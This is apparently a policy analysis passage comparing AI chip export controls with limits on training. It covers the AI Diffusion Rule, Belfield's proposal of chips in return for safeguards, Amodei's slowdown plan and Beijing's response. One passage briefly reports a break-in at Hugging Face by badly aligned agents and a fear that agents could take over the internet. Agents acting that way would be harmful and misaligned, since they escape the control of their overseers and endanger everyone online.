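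In the last two rows, the developers' risks are not independent. Both developers might fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in training methods they share. In these rows, whenever the safer developer would cause a catastrophe, the riskier one would too. If their risks are equal and have a shared cause, denying chips to the follower does not lower the risk, because the leader would fail in the same circumstances. This case is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence. The assumption of independence fits misuse better, since misuse depends more on each company's own safeguards and customers.

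Formal models often assume that one developer's failure harms everyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, research exposes all firms to the same risk of disaster. Assuming a shared harm is different from assuming a shared cause, because two developers can endanger the world for unrelated reasons.

### If denial only delays

The calculation also assumes that denial removes risk permanently. But Chinese models are months behind American ones, so denial has so far worked more like a delay. If the follower reaches the dangerous level a year late with its 10% risk unchanged, the total returns to 14.5%.

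The year of lead time lowers the risk if developers use it to improve safety. If the leader halves its own risk in that time and the follower learns nothing, the total risk is 12.3%, only slightly lower than before. If the follower also adopts the leader's safety methods and halves its risk, the total falls to 7.4%, the same as under the ceiling. By this estimate, most of the benefit of lead time comes from sharing safety research with the developers that the controls hold back.

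Amodei suggests that the leader could also use its year's head start to strengthen defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best of these defences. Stronger defences would make the follower's model less dangerous when it arrived, even if the follower didn't cooperate. This approach works only if people can trust the leader's own model.

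A fixed ceiling can also turn into a delay as algorithms improve. But it slows the leader too, so safety researchers have more time to work before anyone reaches the dangerous level.

On these assumptions, a ceiling that binds everyone would probably lower the risk more than chip controls do, mainly because several of the leading developers are American and the controls do not apply to them. But chip controls already exist, and no government has yet endorsed a ceiling. Suppose a government had to choose between chip controls that remove 60% of the follower's risk and an attempt at a ceiling that would leave the full 14.5% risk if it failed. The attempt would be the better choice only if it had at least an 80% chance of success.

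The United States could also limit its own companies first. If that halved the leader's risk and left the follower's unchanged, the total risk would be 12.3%. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), argues that a domestic limit would also slow the Chinese companies that copy American work. If that slowdown cut the follower's risk by a fifth, the total would be 10.3%, compared with 8.8% under partial denial.

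## Can one set of rules do both jobs?

A government can deny chips to a rival and also limit what everyone may train. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 ranked countries by how far the United States trusted them and set compute quotas and a training threshold. Its limits fell mainly on other countries, so it suited strategic denial better than safety. Two proposals try to serve both aims. One would allow chip sales to any state that accepts safeguards, and the other would slow developers in democracies while denying chips to China.

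### Three tiers of countries

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. Chips were reaching China through third countries, so the rule extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, much as the computer rules of the 1990s had. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* sets out which countries were in each tier.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
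|---|---|---|
| First | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Unlimited |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | A national quota, with more for approved companies |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | Presumption of denial |

Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle tier even though they belong to NATO. CSIS suggests that Washington wanted partners that were both friendly and able to enforce export controls to American standards.

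Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of about 790 million by the end of 2027. This was a single total, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Smaller buyers could each acquire the equivalent of 1,699 H100s without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the quota.

Data-centre operators could get more chips by applying for approval. A company from the United States or a first-tier country needed only one authorisation to build across the middle tier, but it had to meet 19 requirements on matters such as staff vetting, record-keeping and the security of model weights. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and first-tier countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. If it owned a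 million H100s, it could place 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole national quota.

Companies based in the middle tier could have applied for a different authorisation, which would have let them acquire up to about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. Four federal departments would have reviewed each application, partly to check whether the company had cut its dependence on Chinese suppliers.

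The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers who published their weights needed no licence, and neither did approved operators sending weights to a first-tier country.

### What the quota allowed

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota can be converted into chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months:

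10^26 ÷ (49,900 × 0.4 × 9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 5.1 × 10^6 seconds, or 59 days

According to CSIS, the rule was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it defined as 10^26 FLOP. The quota alone could not do that, because a government that put all its country's chips in one data centre could easily have reached the threshold, though most countries would have divided their chips among many buyers. A middle-tier company with 320,000 H100s could have reached it in nine days. The quota therefore limited the number of large developers a country could support more than the size of any one training run.

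The quota was set in TPP, so the computing power it allowed would have stayed the same over time, and better algorithms would have let a country do more with it. CSIS also describes the quota as shrinking, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. But it would have shrunk only relative to the United States and the first tier, where companies could keep buying.

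### Whom the limits spared

Several parts of the rule look activity-based because they restricted an amount of compute or depended on the size of a training run, but each had exceptions.

| Part of the rule | What it restricted | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| National quota | Chip imports to the middle tier | Purchases in the United States and first tier |
| Shares for approved American operators | Where they put their chips | The total number of chips they owned |
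| Licence for weights above 10^26 FLOP | Exports of closed models | Published models, and training itself |

Under the Diffusion Rule, an American or French company could have trained a model of any size at home. For about a week in January 2025, the rule overlapped with an executive order that required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which President Trump then revoked. The order let the government know what Americans were training but did not limit it. The Diffusion Rule used the same threshold to control who abroad could have the resulting models.

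The exemption for published weights made sense for strategic denial, because a licence cannot keep a file from China once anyone can download it. But it was backwards for safety, because a developer would have needed permission to send a dangerous model to one company in Brazil but not to publish it for anyone to download.

CSIS warned that this exemption would push middle-tier countries towards open models and make China, the largest contributor to those models, the leader in them. Chinese open-weight models have since become very popular, but the United States never enforced the rule, so the rule can't have been the main reason.

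The security requirements served both aims. For example, operators had to limit how quickly anyone could copy data from systems that held model weights. That would make a model harder to steal, whether the thief was a Chinese spy or a criminal who planned to remove its safeguards.

### Why the United States dropped the rule

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

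Some of these countries, including Malaysia, stood to lose a lot. Malaysia's quota would have allowed about 62 megawatts of H100s, not counting cooling. The research firm SemiAnalysis had projected that the country would have 3.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. Approved American companies could have filled some of the difference. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts there, which was the kind of access the rule was meant to prevent.

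Some middle-tier countries would have gained. In parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, every purchase of advanced chips already needed a licence, and the rule would have let companies there buy small numbers without one.

CSIS thought resentment could do more lasting harm than lost sales. It expected some middle-tier countries to develop their own, less advanced AI technology together so that they would depend less on Washington. A country that must stay a generation behind has little reason to help enforce the rule, yet the United States needs such countries' customs officers and company records to catch smugglers.

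*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026. The repealing rule also added licence requirements for five more countries, so the United States dropped the national quotas but kept ranking buyers.

### A dangerous ability and a nationality test

The United States controlled finished models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

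Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found, on its own, critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, concern about this kind of ability reportedly led to the directive.

Nationality is a poor test for that danger. Under the directive, an American criminal in Ohio could have used the models, but a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital in Seattle could not. If the models' safeguards had a hole, as the government suspected, the obvious remedy was to withhold the models from everyone until Anthropic had fixed it. The Commerce Department probably chose a nationality test because export law gives officials power over transfers to foreigners, while no federal law lets them withhold a dangerous model from Americans.

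Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the directive was in effect a universal ban, which nobody had planned. This may have been safer than what officials ordered, since it also stopped American hackers. But it took the models away from people who were using them to find and fix flaws. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

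In an essay that June, Amodei called AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Governments that agree with him will not want to depend on a model that another country can switch off within days. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a reserve. The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so the directive gave America's allies a reason to use models from its main rival.

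### Chips in return for safeguards

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a regime in which a country's access to chips would depend on how it regulates AI. He models the regime on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful uses.

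*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* applies this bargain to chips in three stages:

1. Each country regulates its own largest training runs. Developers would at first only notify the government, but regulators could later require a risk assessment, and eventually their approval, before training starts.
2. An International AI Agency checks that national rules meet a common standard. It also promotes research and helps countries share the benefits of AI.
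3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that pass the agency's checks may import the most advanced chips.

Each advanced chip would have a unique identity number in a registry, and inspectors would carry out random audits. Later chips might have built-in features to help with checking.

Belfield's agreement would still be actor-based, because it determines which countries may buy chips, but a country could change its status by changing its conduct. China, for example, could qualify by regulating its developers and letting the agency check that it does so. Under current US law, a company headquartered in Beijing faces the same restrictions however carefully it trains its models.

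The threat of losing supply could also be stronger for AI chips than for nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that coordinates nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers.

This advantage depends on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield suggests the largest run of 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take tens of millions of H100s and about 5 gigawatts of power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

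It is also unclear who would deny chips to the United States if it failed the checks. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory, but both depend on American protection. The nuclear treaty is similarly unequal, because it lets five countries keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to pursue disarmament. India never joined, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the usual conditions in 2008 anyway. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

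The nuclear record is still better than many people expected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 could have them within about a decade. The treaty was part of the reason, and American security guarantees also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan not to acquire their own.

Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together. Agreements with adversaries would come in its last phase. China may find this proposal harder to accept, because it could follow every rule while its rivals owned the most powerful models.

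### Slower at home, no chips for China

In his 12 September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

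- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that an employee has, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
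- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also urged the US government to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Amodei also wanted action against smuggling and remote access. Two months later, the US rule on rented chips partly addressed remote access.

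In November, Amodei restated the third step as seeking cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, pace frontier development, and set a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei supports three of the chip bills before Congress: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

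Amodei gives each job to a separate rule. Limits on activity would restrain developers in democracies, and chip controls would hold China back while those developers slowed down. Democratic governments could do both without China's consent, which makes his plan easier to start than Belfield's, though its last step would need it.

In this plan, chip controls buy time for safety, but Amodei also expects them to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he calls the period when AI will matter most geopolitically. In May 2026 Anthropic said the task for America and its allies was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". China would therefore have reason to doubt that the controls would end once developers had made AI safer.

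### Beijing's answer

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

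The Global Times also interviewed Chinese experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which appears on People's Daily Online. Technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei was protecting his company from Chinese open-source competitors. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains influence and a higher valuation if the public believes its technology will decide the fate of nations.

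A state newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of the range of opinion in China. Anthropic's warnings about AI could be right despite its commercial interest, and Chinese companies have an equally clear interest in getting more chips.

American officials have made the suspicion easier to believe. The day after Amodei's essay, President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". That week the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its lead over China. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate aimed to contain China.

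According to ABC News, the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for the country to move faster in setting up a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But the terms of cooperation are in dispute. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on frontier safety looks like if the United States also restricts China's access to compute.

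### Would a rival accept limits and denial together?

The Cold War suggests that Amodei's position is not contradictory. Under the CoCom embargo, the United States would not sell advanced computers to the Soviet Union. While the embargo was in force, the two countries signed agreements in 1972, 1987 and 1991 limiting missiles, the Soviet Union's most important weapons.

But the Soviet Union already had about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, so the missile treaties preserved a rough equality, and CoCom denied it other goods. China is behind in AI, and the United States would be denying it chips while also asking it to limit what it does with chips. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress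 to win limits that bind both countries.

A threat of this kind works only if complying ends the punishment. The table shows how China's choice would depend on American chip policy.

| American policy | If China accepts limits | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Denial whatever China does | Limits on training, few chips | No limits, few chips |
| Chips on condition | Limits on training, more chips | No limits, few chips |
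| Free sale | Limits on training, more chips | No limits, more chips |

Only the conditional policy makes access to chips a reason to accept limits. Under Amodei's plan, China would be in the first row, so it would need another reason. It might have one, because a limit that also bound American companies would stop them from pulling further ahead, and China faces the same danger as the United States from a model that nobody can control. A limit that slowed only China would offer neither benefit.

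### What conditional access could change

The United States already attaches conditions to some chip sales, but the January 2026 rule on H200s does not require Chinese buyers to test their models or report large training runs. The Commerce Department could add conditions that require a Chinese developer, for example, to keep its chips at registered sites, report any training run above 10^25 FLOP and let outside evaluators test the resulting model.

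The offer would be large. The rule could allow about a million H200s, equal to roughly half of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. But few have arrived, partly because Beijing has discouraged purchases. If China will not take many chips on the current terms, it is unlikely to accept inspections to get them.

A seller can't easily recover chips after the buyer breaks a promise. Renting avoids this problem because the data centre can cut off a customer at any moment, and US officials could approve large rentals only for Chinese customers who accept safety conditions. But Lee points out that each country wants to avoid depending on technology the other controls, and the ability to cut off Chinese customers gives the United States that control.

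China would also need to trust the United States to keep its side of the bargain. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules, and the US government then restricted it. A Chinese developer could let inspectors in and lose its supply of chips a year later because of a new president or a trade dispute. A treaty or an international agency like Belfield's would make such a reversal harder, though not impossible.

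The two aims conflict most clearly if China does comply. If inspectors confirmed that its developers were testing their models properly and respecting a common limit, a government that mainly wanted to prevent catastrophe would sell the chips, but one that mainly wanted to keep its lead would still refuse, because every sale would shrink that lead. The United States would have to decide which aim comes first before it made the offer, or China would have no reason to trust it.

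A smaller step could come before that decision. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Inspectors from both countries could test their methods on a few data centres while the chip controls stayed in place.
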